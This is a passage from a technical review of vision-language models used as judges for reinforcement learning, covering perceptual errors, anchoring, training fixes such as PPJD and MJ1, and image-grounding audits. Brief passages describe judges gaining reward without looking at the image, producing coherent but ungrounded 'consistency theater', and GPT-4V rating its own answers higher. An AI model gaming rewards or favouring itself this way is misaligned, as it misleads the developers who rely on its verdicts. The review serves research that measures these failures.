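Park and colleagues use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's failure to penalise an answer whose description contradicts the image. Take a correct answer and a false one to the same question, and let s be the judge's score. The judge makes an error when

s(false answer) ≥ s(correct answer)

Equal scores count as an error, so the standard is stricter than a forced choice between the two. What the judge itself makes of the image then determines the type of error:

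- misreading: s(false) ≥ s(correct), and the judge's reading of the image ≠ the facts
- anchoring: s(false) ≥ s(correct), and the judge's reading of the image = the facts

A judge makes a misreading error when it gets the image wrong and rewards an answer that sounds logical. In an anchoring error, the judge can read the image correctly but relies on the answer's description of it when scoring.

The verdict alone often does not show which of these happened. In another example, an answer claims that the yellow line in a graph lies above the "web green" line throughout. The human score was again 1 out of 5, but Flex-Judge repeated the claim approvingly and gave the answer 5. It may have misread the graph or copied the claim without checking.

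To separate misreading from anchoring, Park and colleagues asked the judge the question directly, without any answers to compare. They counted its error on the pair as misreading if it replied wrongly and as anchoring if it replied correctly. The pairs came from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, and each false answer was a copy of the correct one with altered visual details. The last row of the table shows Perception-Judge, which Park and colleagues trained to correct the problem.

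| Judge | All errors (%) | Misreading (%) | Anchoring (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 69.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 76.6 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 14.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 85.7 |

In their conference slides, Park and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a more significant problem than failing to see the image. Anchoring does account for more of the errors, but this is partly because judges read most images correctly and so have more opportunities to make anchoring errors. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 80% of the direct questions correctly (an invented figure). It would then have ranked the false answer at least as high as the true one in 16.4 of every 80 pairs it could read (21%) and 14.0 of every 20 it could not (70%), so better vision would still prevent many errors.

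### Why a correct reply is only a proxy

A model may read an image differently when judging than when answering a direct question about it. The direct question is short and contains no false description of the image, whereas a judge has to read two answers and usually writes a long assessment before giving its scores. A correct reply to the direct question can also be a lucky guess or come from general knowledge, and an incorrect one may have nothing to do with vision. The question about Nobel Prizes, for example, requires a subtraction as well as two numbers from the table.

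Random variation could also inflate the anchoring figure. A hypothetical judge might read the relevant fact correctly 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, and always score according to what it has read. It misjudges 20 of 100 pairs, all because of misreadings. When the researchers ask it directly about those 20 pairs, it makes a fresh attempt and answers 16 correctly. The method would classify those 16 errors as anchoring, although this judge never anchors. Real judges are surely more consistent between attempts, and asking each question several times would show how much more.

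The difference between the first two judges in the table is another reason for caution. In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) made Flex-Judge by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 written judgments of text answers, with no images. More text data made it worse at judging images, which they attribute to the model losing some of its ability to process them. Text-only training should not improve a model's vision, yet misreading errors fell by 4.6 points and anchoring errors by only 2.3. A misreading error is counted only when both the reply and the ranking are wrong, so a judge can make fewer of them by getting better at ranking answers about images it can't read.

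Despite these caveats, the Nobel Prize example is evidence that anchoring is not just an artefact. It needs no proxy, because the correct numbers appear in the judge's own verdict. The table makes the share of errors like this one look more certain than it is.

### Bad reasoning gives an answer away

Park and colleagues also compared the correct answers with copies that contained both a visual error and a reasoning error. The untrained judges preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When the copy had only a visual error and its reasoning remained plausible, their accuracy was more than 10 points lower.

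Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that existing judges reliably reject an answer with a visual error only if its reasoning is also bad. That is reasonable, but judges may also reject these answers more reliably because two kinds of error give them more to find. The experiment did not include a copy with only a reasoning error, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The result matters for training because judges miss purely visual errors most often. As policies get better at reasoning and make fewer obvious logical mistakes, more of their remaining errors will be of this kind.

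### Three versions of one answer

The remedy starts with a training set called the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset (PPJD). Park and colleagues built it from MMPR, a collection of preference pairs on questions about images, in four steps:

1. **Check the preferred answer.** A strong VLM such as GPT-5 compares it with the known solution, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. Only correct answers stay in.
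2. **List visual facts.** The VLM names three to six details that matter to the question and that the question's text does not reveal, such as "6 objects" or "cyan cylinder".
3. **Change what the answer says about them.** The VLM writes a copy with the same format and the same logic, but with one or a few false details.
4. **Damage the reasoning too.** It writes another copy that has false details and a logical error.

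Both copies must reach a wrong final answer, and a filter removes those that don't.

For example, suppose a picture shows six blocks, two of them cyan, and the question is how many are not cyan. The correct answer is 6 − 2 = 4. The copy with a visual error has seven blocks instead of six, so its answer is 7 − 2 = 5. The copy with both errors also has seven blocks, but adds the cyan ones instead of subtracting them, so its answer is 7 + 2 = 9. A reader can reject the last answer without the picture, but has to count the blocks to choose between the other two.

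Park and colleagues say the set has 3,000 items, although the category counts add up to 3,800. General questions about photographs make up 45%, and the rest cover science, mathematics, text in images, charts and image quality. The released version, *PPJD 3k*, stores the correct ranking as letters, such as "CBA", and shuffles the three answers, so a judge can't earn a reward by always favouring the same position.

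### A reward for the right order

The judge scores all three answers, and its scores imply a ranking. The right ranking is the correct answer first, the copy with a visual error second and the copy with both errors last. GRPO then trains the judge with a reward that depends on how many of the three possible pairs it put in the wrong order:

reward = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / 3

A verdict in the wrong format gets nothing. Consider two rankings of the answers about the blocks:

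- **5, then 4, then 9.** The judge has put the visual error above the correct answer, but both are rightly above the answer with two errors. One pair is wrong, so the reward is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.
- **5, then 9, then 4.** Both false answers are above the correct one. Two pairs are wrong, so the reward is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

(Park and colleagues describe the reward as based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter edits that turn one sequence into another. The values they list match the count of misordered pairs instead. Plain Levenshtein distance would give every wrong ranking of three answers the same reward, 1/3.)

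GRPO compares five verdicts on each item. If three of them rank the answer with the visual error first, as in the first ranking above, and two get the order right, the average reward is 0.8. The two correct verdicts get an advantage of +1.22 and the other three get −0.82, so training makes the correct ranking more likely.

A judge can get much of the reward without using the image. Suppose it can recognise the answer with bad reasoning and ranks the other two at random. Half of its rankings will be right and half will have one pair wrong, for an average reward of 5/6. Only the remaining sixth depends on the image. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, that sixth can still strongly influence training, but only if there is no easier way to get it.

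Another weakness is that the reward penalises two quite different mistakes equally. Ranking the answer with the visual error above the correct one lowers the reward by one third, and so does ranking the two wrong answers in the wrong order. The first mistake would matter much more, because it would teach a policy to hallucinate.

### Fewer errors on edited answers

Training Flex-Judge this way produced Perception-Judge-Flex, which cut the error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Anchoring errors fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and misreading errors fell by a little over a quarter. In the Nobel Prize example, the trained judge flagged that the answer's numbers did not match the table and marked the answer as inaccurate.

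The improvement may be partly specific to this test. The test questions came from a different collection than the training questions, but the false answers had the same kind of edit. A model had written those edits, while the correct answers were originals, so the judge could have learned to recognise edited text, as text-only reward models did with POVID's injected errors. Park and colleagues do not report Perception-Judge's accuracy without the images, or with the image edited instead of the answer.

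Perception-Judge also still misses some visual errors. One answer, which received a human score of 1 out of 5, claims that a man is holding a plate at a 90-degree angle. Perception-Judge accepted the claim as readily as the untrained judges did. Park and colleagues attribute such failures to the trouble current VLMs have with depth and complex spatial relationships.

### Smaller gains on human preferences

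Park and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with the human preferences and scores in MLLM-as-a-Judge. The answers in that dataset came from real models and contain whatever errors those models made. This test is more independent, but it is also less specific, because people had many reasons for their preferences besides visual accuracy.

The table gives accuracy on pairs without ties, and the average correlation between a judge's scores and human scores over the benchmark's 14 datasets.

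| Judge | Pairs (%) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B, as Ko and colleagues reported it | 65.5 | 0.332 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B, rerun by Park and colleagues | 62.3 | 0.303 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 64.5 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 66.3 | 0.356 |
| Perception-Judge-Qwen3-4B | 69.1 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 0.439 |

Training raised accuracy on pairs by 2.2 points for Flex-Judge and 2.8 for Qwen3-VL, compared with the 9.1 points that Flex-Judge gained on edited answers. The rerun of Flex-Judge is the fairer baseline because Park and colleagues tested both versions in the same way. But the rerun scored 3.2 points lower than Ko and colleagues had reported, a larger difference than the 2.2-point gain from training. A 32-billion-parameter version of Flex-Judge improved by 1.5 points, from 69.4% to 70.9%.

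The correlations in the table are plain averages of the 14 results. Park and colleagues report higher averages, 0.404 for Flex-Judge and 0.466 for Perception-Judge-Flex, but the 14 results beside those figures average 0.303 and 0.350. They do not explain the difference, though they may have pooled the answers from all the datasets before calculating the correlation. Their figure for GPT-4o, which they took from another paper, is a plain average.

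In the printed figures, Perception-Judge-Flex is ahead of GPT-4o by 0.466 to 0.439, and the paper describes the two as comparable at scoring single answers. When both scores are calculated as plain averages, Perception-Judge-Flex is well behind GPT-4o. It still outperforms the untrained judge on either calculation.

The paper also overstates its results for ranking several answers at once when it claims to beat most proprietary models. The measure is distance from the human ranking, so lower is better. The best 4B judge scored 0.444, worse than both proprietary models in the same comparison, GPT-4V (0.361) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (0.432).

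### How much the visual edits contributed

In an ablation, Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge in three ways, each on 10,000 examples. The first used ordinary preference pairs from MMPR. The second used PPJD with a reward for ordering two of the answers, and the third used PPJD with the reward for ordering all three. The correlations are again plain averages.

| Training data | Reward | Pairs (%) | Correlation with human scores |
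|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.3 | 0.303 |
| MMPR | Order of two answers | 64.1 | 0.332 |
| PPJD | Order of two answers | 64.4 | 0.328 |
| PPJD | Order of three answers | 64.8 | 0.359 |

Most of the improvement on pairs came from ordinary preference data. Replacing it with the visual edits added 0.3 points, and ranking three answers instead of two added another 0.4. The edits made no clear difference to the correlation either, but the three-way ranking raised it.

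There is little evidence that visual edits make a better judge in general. They may still have reduced the errors on edited answers, as they were designed to do. The ablation doesn't show whether they did, because it reports only agreement with people, not the rates of misreading and anchoring. If training on ordinary pairs had also cut the error rate from 23.5% to around 14%, the visual edits would have been unnecessary.

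### MJ1 and fading attention to the image

MJ1, the judge that Kumar and colleagues tested on Multimodal RewardBench 2, addresses the same problem by changing the order in which the judge writes its assessment, rather than by training on edited answers.

When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism weights the earlier tokens, including the image's. Kumar and colleagues argue that the image gets less weight as the text gets longer. A judge normally gives its scores at the end of a long discussion, when the image has the least influence and the wording of the answers has the most. This would explain why a model can reply correctly to a short question and still misjudge an answer. They also cite a finding that models which hallucinate objects in long captions correctly say those objects are absent when asked directly.

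Low attention to the image in a judge's later layers doesn't prove that the judge has lost the visual information. In one experiment, researchers removed half of a VLM's image tokens after the second layer with almost no loss of performance. The later layers may ignore the image, or the model may have already copied what it needed into the text tokens. The second explanation fits the results of another system, which mixed visual information into the text early on and then matched full performance with one image token instead of 576.

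If attention does fade, the judge should record visual details as early as possible. MJ1 therefore describes the images before checking each answer's claims and giving a score.

Flex-Judge lacked this explicit check in the Nobel Prize example. It had already written the right numbers, so describing the table earlier would not have helped by itself, but checking the claim "Canada had 7" against the observation "Canada had 8" might have.

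This order does not fully protect the judge from anchoring. The prompt contains both answers, so the judge has already processed them when it starts to describe the images, and it can repeat a false claim in its description. With BIRCH, GPT-4o similarly copied a wrong number of likes from an answer into its own reference. Having the judge describe the images before it receives the answers would avoid this.

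### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1 on 70,000 examples: 12,000 on images made from text, 38,000 on image editing and 20,000 from RLAIF-V. The model first learned to imitate written judgments. GRPO then trained it with the reward

reward = format (up to 0.2) + correct choice (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

The consistency reward is computed by swapping the two answers in a finished judgment, along with every mention of them in the observations, claims and checks. The assessment and scores are deleted, and the judge writes them again. It earns the reward if it still prefers the same answer in its new position. Before this reward was added, the judge chose the answer in position A about twice as often as the one in position B, although each was right equally often. Afterwards the two rates were nearly equal.

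Swapping the order of the answers is a good test for position bias but a poor one for visual grounding. A judge with a strong informativeness bias would pass because it would choose the more detailed answer in either order. A judge that makes false observations can also pass, since it repeats them after the swap with only the answer labels exchanged.

Kumar and colleagues argue that invented observations would lead to arbitrary checks, which would not reverse reliably. But they accept that a model could produce "consistency theater", text that is coherent and reverses correctly but is unrelated to the image. They also point out that the consistency reward can encourage grounding only if the training data includes pairs that a judge can't decide from the text alone.

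### Ablations on the untrained model

The ablations all use the untrained base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. MJ1's steps helped it more on image editing than on reasoning. The reasoning gain of 1.7 points is only eight or nine of 500 pairs and could easily be chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that editing gained more because a judge has to compare fine visual details to see whether an edit worked.

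They also varied the images given to the model. Consistency was highest with the right images, lowest with images from other examples, and in between with a blank grey square. Their explanation is that a model with no image invents observations that may happen to agree with the answers, while a model with the wrong image describes it accurately, and the answers then contradict the description. This is good evidence that the written observations depend on the image.

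Accuracy fell to near chance with both the wrong images and the blank square. This drop is less informative than it seems. In the image editing task, the answers are themselves images, so replacing them leaves the judge almost nothing to compare. On the reasoning task, the model started only about five points above chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Training raised the average on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.5% for the base model to 77.0%. MJ1's lead of 0.7 points over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error on 4,000 pairs, but the results for individual tasks differ more:

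| Task | MJ1 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an image from text | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| Editing an image | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Writing text with images in it | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning about images | 76.4 | 79.5 |

MJ1 leads on the two tasks that most of its training data came from. On reasoning, the task closest to judging whether an answer is true to a picture, it scored 19 points higher than the base model but lower than Gemini. Kumar and colleagues did not train a version without the written observations or without the consistency reward, so most of the improvement could come from training on 70,000 examples of judging. They also did not measure how often MJ1 describes an image correctly and then rewards an answer that contradicts the description.

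## Tests of whether a judge uses the image

Two audits from 2026 kept the answer fixed, changed the image and checked whether judges' verdicts changed. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues removed the image or replaced it with an unrelated one. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban edited the image so that a false answer became true. Both audits found judges whose verdicts stayed the same when they should have changed, but an unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that a judge ignores the image than it appears.

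### Nine changes to the input

MM-JudgeBias has 1,804 items drawn from 29 existing datasets. A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine changes to the input. Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking").

Five of the changes should lower the score. They replace the image with a black one, delete the question, do both at once, swap in an unrelated question, or swap in an unrelated image. The measure for these changes is Bias-Deviation:

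BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. If a score falls from 9 to 8, the result is 1/8, or 0.125. A fall from 9 to 1 gives the maximum of 1, and a rise counts as zero. The average leaves out answers that originally scored 1, since their scores cannot fall.

The other four changes should make no difference. They add a caption to the question, add an irrelevant image to a text-only task, alter the picture's appearance, or print words from the question on it. Bias-Conformity measures how stable the score is:

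BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The same fall from 9 to 8 gives 0.875 here. High values are good on both measures.

A Bias-Deviation of 0.2 can mean that every score fell a fifth of the way to the minimum, or that one score in five fell all the way. Random variation also raises the figure, because increases in score don't cancel out decreases. If a judge's 9s turned into 8s and 10s equally often, it would get 0.06 without reacting to the change.

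### A black image and the wrong image

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, not thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.958 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

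GPT-5.1 gave almost every answer the minimum score when the question was unrelated, so it can recognise a mismatch. But when the image was unrelated, answers lost only about 30% of the points they could have lost. Gemini 3 Pro penalised both mismatches nearly in full.

In one example, the task is to add up the numbers along a spiral drawn through a grid, starting again from zero after every 5. GPT-5.1 scored the answer 10 out of 10 both with the grid and with a black image. In its assessment with the black image, it still cited the order of the numbers "from the spiral in the image."

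A Qwen3-VL judge made a different mistake when scoring an answer about two sums in a financial report, which had been swapped for a photograph of elephants. The judge wrote that the picture showed elephants and contained no financial data, but concluded that this did not affect whether the answer completed the task. Flex-Judge had likewise noted the problem and disregarded it in the case of the Nobel Prize table.

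### Whether to lower the score or decline

A low score is clearly right for an unrelated image, because the image does not support the answer's claims about it. A black image is harder to interpret because the file may have failed to load, leaving the judge with no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

When the image is missing during training, it would be better for the judge to decline to score the answers than to give them low scores. In GRPO, every answer in a group is missing the same image, so lowering all their scores equally doesn't change the advantages. Any remaining differences between the scores must come from the wording or from chance, and the policy would still learn from them. If the judge declined, the developer could discard the item.

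The standard prompt in MM-JudgeBias requires a number, which could make judges look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges, allowing them to answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini declined 87.3% of the time when both the question and the image were missing, but only 8.8% of the time when the image was black and 4.0% when it was unrelated. On the black-image items it still scored, its Bias-Deviation was 0.123, compared with 0.111 in the original test. So the lack of an option to decline does not explain its low result.

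The wording of the prompt explains more. The judge is told to base its assessment "strictly" on how well the answer follows the instruction, and is not told to check the answer against the picture. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to examine the image as well, its black-image figure rose to 0.225. It rose to 0.372 when they also told it to list the question's requirements and check each one. The longer prompt made scores slightly less stable under harmless changes, with average Bias-Conformity falling from 0.916 to 0.889.

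Some items also don't need the image as much as the test assumes. In one black-image item, the question is whether a building used for large-scale logistics is more likely to have textured brick or smooth metal panels. The answer being judged is metal, on the grounds that warehouses usually have it. A judge could reasonably give that answer a good score without seeing the building.

### Limits of swapped and altered images

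An unrelated image is easy to recognise. A judge needs only a rough impression of the elephants to see that they are not a financial report, but must look much more closely to notice that there is no bench beside the woman on the phone. A high score on the swapped-image test therefore doesn't show that a judge can catch an ordinary visual hallucination.

The result may also depend on the replacement image. In MM-JudgeBias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to an unrelated image than to a black one (0.905 against 0.556 with thinking). Khanbayov and Kurban found the reverse, with the model's verdict changing on 90% of items when the image was blank but only 33% when it came from another item. The audits used different tasks and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the reversal is that Khanbayov and Kurban's replacement could be another chart of the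 same kind, which is harder to recognise as wrong.

Altering an image in a supposedly harmless way can change the correct answer. The appearance changes in MM-JudgeBias include mirroring the image and turning it upside down. One of the paper's examples asks for a slope measured from the bottom-left dot of a figure, and flipping the figure could change the correct slope. A judge that noticed this and adjusted its score would lose points for instability.

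Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges of image editing by adding 13 kinds of irrelevant cue to 1,196 real edits. They used models, controls and human inspection to verify that the quality of the requested edit had not changed. Irrelevant visual elements still shifted the judges' scores, and did so more than changes to the whole image. The three measures they used (stability under these cues, agreement with people and consistency when the candidates swap places) gave different results, so a judge that does well on one may not do well on another.

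### Editing the image to make a false answer true

Khanbayov and Kurban changed one relevant detail of the image and left the rest alone. Suppose the tallest bar in a chart is red:

1. Write a correct answer with its reasoning, and a copy that says the tallest bar is blue.
2. Show the judge the original chart and have it score both answers.
3. Recolour the tallest bar blue, which makes the false answer true.
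4. Have the judge score the same false answer with the edited chart.

A judge that uses the chart should reject the false answer at step 2 and accept it at step 4. Some verdicts may change for no good reason, so the test also includes a version of the original image that has been saved again without changing its content. The Verdict Grounding Score is

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-saving

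An image-blind judge scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The score measures whether the verdict depends on the image, not whether it is correct. A judge that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would also score 1.

The error-detection rate uses only step 2. It is the share of items on which the judge, given the original image, scores the correct answer above the false copy. If the two texts are equally plausible, an image-blind judge can't exceed one half, and it will do worse if it often gives both the same score. Park and colleagues used a test of this general kind for Perception-Judge.

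Making the texts equally plausible was difficult. For ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, Khanbayov and Kurban used US maps with one state highlighted and asked for its capital. At first, judges could find the false answer without the map because the text named the state and the false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options. Fixing these leaks cut the set from 48 items to 22.

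### Why a low score may mean a missed edit

An edit can change a judge's verdict only if it changes what the judge takes the image to show. If the judge still reads the recoloured bar as red, it will reject the false answer again. An image-blind judge would also repeat its verdict, so the Verdict Grounding Score can't distinguish the two judges.

People can miss edits too. Khanbayov and Kurban tried recolouring objects in GQA, a collection of everyday photographs, but after seven rounds of improvements human reviewers accepted only 70% of the edits. In 16 of the 30 failures, the colour had changed but not visibly. They left GQA out, so the audit provides little evidence about ordinary photographs.

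The error-detection rate makes it possible to estimate how many edits a judge misses, given three assumptions:

- **One detail decides the verdict.** The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of that detail matches the answer's claim.
- **The texts are interchangeable.** The correct and false answers are equally plausible without the image, and the judge scores them on the same scale.
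- **Misreadings miss the false value.** If the judge misreads the original image, it never lands on exactly the value that the false answer gives.

The judge then scores the correct answer higher exactly when it reads the original image correctly, so the error-detection rate equals its reading accuracy on original images. In the same way, its verdict on the false answer changes exactly when it reads the edited image correctly. Subtracting the two accuracies gives

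missed edits = error-detection rate − VGS − share of verdicts that change after re-saving

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the averages over four datasets are

0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14

On this account, the judge read the relevant detail correctly in 87% of the original images and 73% of the edited ones. The 14-point difference is a net figure, because any edited images that the judge read correctly after misreading the originals would offset some of the edits it missed.

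The third assumption fails on two of the four datasets, HallusionBench and MathVista, because their details have only two possible values. A judge that misreads a yes/no detail will always get the false value. If it misreads the original image and then reads the edited one correctly, it accepts the false answer both times, and the formula counts the correct reading as a failure. Most of Gemini's 0.14 comes from HallusionBench. On the charts, where a wrong reading can take many values, the figure is 0.72 − 0.61 − 0.00 = 0.11.

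The two measures can also differ for reasons other than missed edits. The Verdict Grounding Score counts a change only if the judge's score crosses a pass mark, while detection requires only a sufficiently clear difference between two answers. For example, a judge with a pass mark of 5 might give the correct answer 8 and the false one 6, then raise the false one to 8 after the edit. Although it responded correctly to the image at every step, its Verdict Grounding Score is zero because no score crossed 5.

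Which measure matters more depends on how the judge is used. A developer who filters data with a pass mark needs the judge to score correct answers above it and incorrect ones below it. For GRPO, it is enough that the judge consistently scores the correct answer slightly higher.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the missed-edit explanation further by changing a bar's value by different amounts in 511 edited charts. If judges were missing small changes, their verdicts should have followed large ones more often. Three of the four judges showed no such pattern, and the fourth barely changed. This result is the strongest evidence against the explanation, although judges may still miss edits for reasons other than size.

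### Six false alarms

Across nine judges and four datasets, the error-detection rate was at least as high as the Verdict Grounding Score in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, had only 16 items. Khanbayov and Kurban then predicted in writing that the same pattern would hold for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it, and it held on all four datasets.

They call it a false alarm when a judge has a Verdict Grounding Score below 0.20 but an error-detection rate above one half. An auditor who relied on the first number would conclude that the judge ignores the image, and the second would contradict this. There were six:

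| Judge | Dataset | Items | VGS | Error-detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3 | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3 | MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

The paper describes all six as certified, which is too strong for the last four. A judge that guessed on 104 items would score 0.58 or more about 7% of the time, and 0.51 on 100 items is about what guessing would produce. The open-weight judges also scored up to 0.60 on HallusionBench without the image. A rate near one half would be stronger evidence of image use for a judge that often gives tied scores, but the paper does not report each judge's rate without the image.

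The Llama result is much stronger. On all 22 maps, the judge scored the correct capital above the false one. The best rate without the map was 0.64, and at that rate a judge would get all 22 right about once in 18,000 attempts. Yet the Llama judge's pass-or-fail verdict never changed when the map was edited, blank or swapped for another image, so all three tests would have classified it as image-blind.

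A missed edit probably does not explain this case. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but its scores rarely crossed the pass mark. The paper does not specify which answer these scores belong to. If it was the false one, the score moved in the wrong direction, since the edit had made that answer true. When Khanbayov and Kurban checked the theory by asking judges to name the relevant detail directly, the largest discrepancy in the audit, 0.86, was for Llama on these maps. The formula for missed edits therefore fails in the case that is also the clearest false alarm.

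A high error-detection rate also has limits, because it depends on which errors the auditor injects. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with people on 120 descriptions of scientific figures. The judge was fairly good at identifying wrong numbers, with an F1 of 0.70, but caught only 7% of the invented content that people had flagged. Khanbayov and Kurban injected errors by replacing a true value with a false one, so their rates may overstate how well a judge would catch a mention of an object that is not in the image.

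### Choosing among several answers

For training, a developer needs to know whether either measure predicts how often a judge will reward a visually wrong answer. Khanbayov and Kurban had eight judges choose among a correct answer and several wrong ones. On ChartQA, the share of visually wrong choices ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 8% and 55%.)

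Neither measure reliably predicted these choices. The rank correlation between the Verdict Grounding Score and the share of wrong choices was 0.00 on ChartQA and −0.42 on ScienceQA. For the error-detection rate, it was −0.66 on ScienceQA and +0.60 on ChartQA, where judges with better detection tended to choose wrong answers more often. With eight judges, these correlations are not reliable evidence of a relationship in either direction.

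Claude accounts for much of the reversal. On the charts it had the lowest error-detection rate, 0.21, and a Verdict Grounding Score of 0.04, yet it made the fewest wrong choices. Khanbayov and Kurban note that a judge that abstains can put the correct answer first without having detected any error, presumably because of how the experiment resolves ties. If so, Claude's good result is little evidence of how well it perceives the charts.

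### Why removing the image may cost little accuracy

Zou and colleagues' image reliance score for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge was only 1.0, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the judge barely uses the images, because accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a judge gets 65 of 100 pairs right without the images and 66 with them. The images may have corrected 11 verdicts and made 10 others wrong, in which case 21 verdicts depended on them.

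The image also adds more when the wording doesn't reveal the answer, as on Khanbayov and Kurban's maps. GPT-4o's Verdict Grounding Score on the maps was 0.95, meaning its verdict followed the edit on 21 of the 22. On the charts, the score was only 0.27 and the error-detection rate was 0.58. GPT-4o can use an image, but how well it does so varies greatly between tasks.

When the text contains almost no clues, removing or swapping the image reduces judges' accuracy to about chance. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) showed judges pictures produced by two to four computer vision methods and asked which was best by a named criterion, such as sharpness. The correct choice was the one claimed to be best in the original research paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 68.6% of the time, against 32.2% for guessing. With blank tiles or pictures from another question, all six judges in this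 part of the study fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%. They mostly guessed, and only two ever declined to answer, on at most 8.7% of the questions.

Cai and colleagues also removed the images, from single answers to questions about them, and used a measure that separates a judge's eye for errors from its strictness:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With the images and no added justification, GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers and 9.5% of correct ones, which gives d′ = −0.37 − (−1.31) = 0.94. A judge that rejected both equally often would score zero, however strict it was. This matters because a judge may become harsher when it has no image, which would raise its Bias-Deviation in MM-JudgeBias without making it better at identifying errors. Cai and colleagues tested 11 judges,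 each without a justification and with three kinds of justification. Blank images lowered d′ in 40 of the 44 cases, so the judges got useful information from the images.

These studies are all recent, but the judges they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had fallen behind stronger models by the end of 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average Verdict Grounding Score in the audit that included it, and most of the other judges in that audit were at least a generation older. Newer models may therefore use images more, although one model is not enough to establish a trend.

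A judge can also depend on the image without checking the claim against it. When Vu and colleagues removed the criterion and asked only which picture was better overall, the six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. They evidently used the pictures, but mostly to assess general quality rather than the property in the question.

Visual evidence can make judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a test on everyday photographs, Cai and colleagues found that 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers presented alone and 57.5% of those with a plausible justification. The rejection rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, although the box showed only where the object was.

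## VLFeedback and the habits that AI labels teach

A judge's preferences matter most when its verdicts are used as training data. VLFeedback is one of the datasets that gave reward models misleading text cues. We can use it to trace one habit, hedging, from a judge's scores to its labels and then to a policy trained on those labels.

### How GPT-4V labelled 82,000 questions

For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) gathered 82,385 questions and instructions about 67,000 images. At least four models, chosen at random from a pool of 12, answered each one. The pool was GPT-4V and 11 open VLMs from 2023, including two versions of LLaVA-RLHF. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. It rated all the answers to a question in one request, which kept the cost to about $0.004 per question.

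Each set of four answers gives up to six pairs, and the full dataset has 399,400 pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher average rating across helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics counted as preferred, and ties were discarded. Visual faithfulness therefore makes up only a third of the score. If two answers have the same ethics rating, one rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats one rated 2 for helpfulness and 5 for faithfulness. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings also had very similar distributions, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating.

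One question asks for the main objects in a photograph. One answer was "a cow and a calf, both standing in a barn." Another took about 200 words, called the picture black and white, described ear tags and added that there "may be other cattle visible through windows." GPT-4V identified the black-and-white claim as wrong but still gave the long answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness. It gave the short answer 1 on both because it detected no calf. All the human annotators who checked this pair disagreed with GPT-4V. They thought the ear tags were a hallucination and the long answer was badly written.

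GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of 200 sampled pairs, as often as people agreed with one another. Li, Xie and colleagues nevertheless warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. It also gave its own answers an average rating of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next best model.

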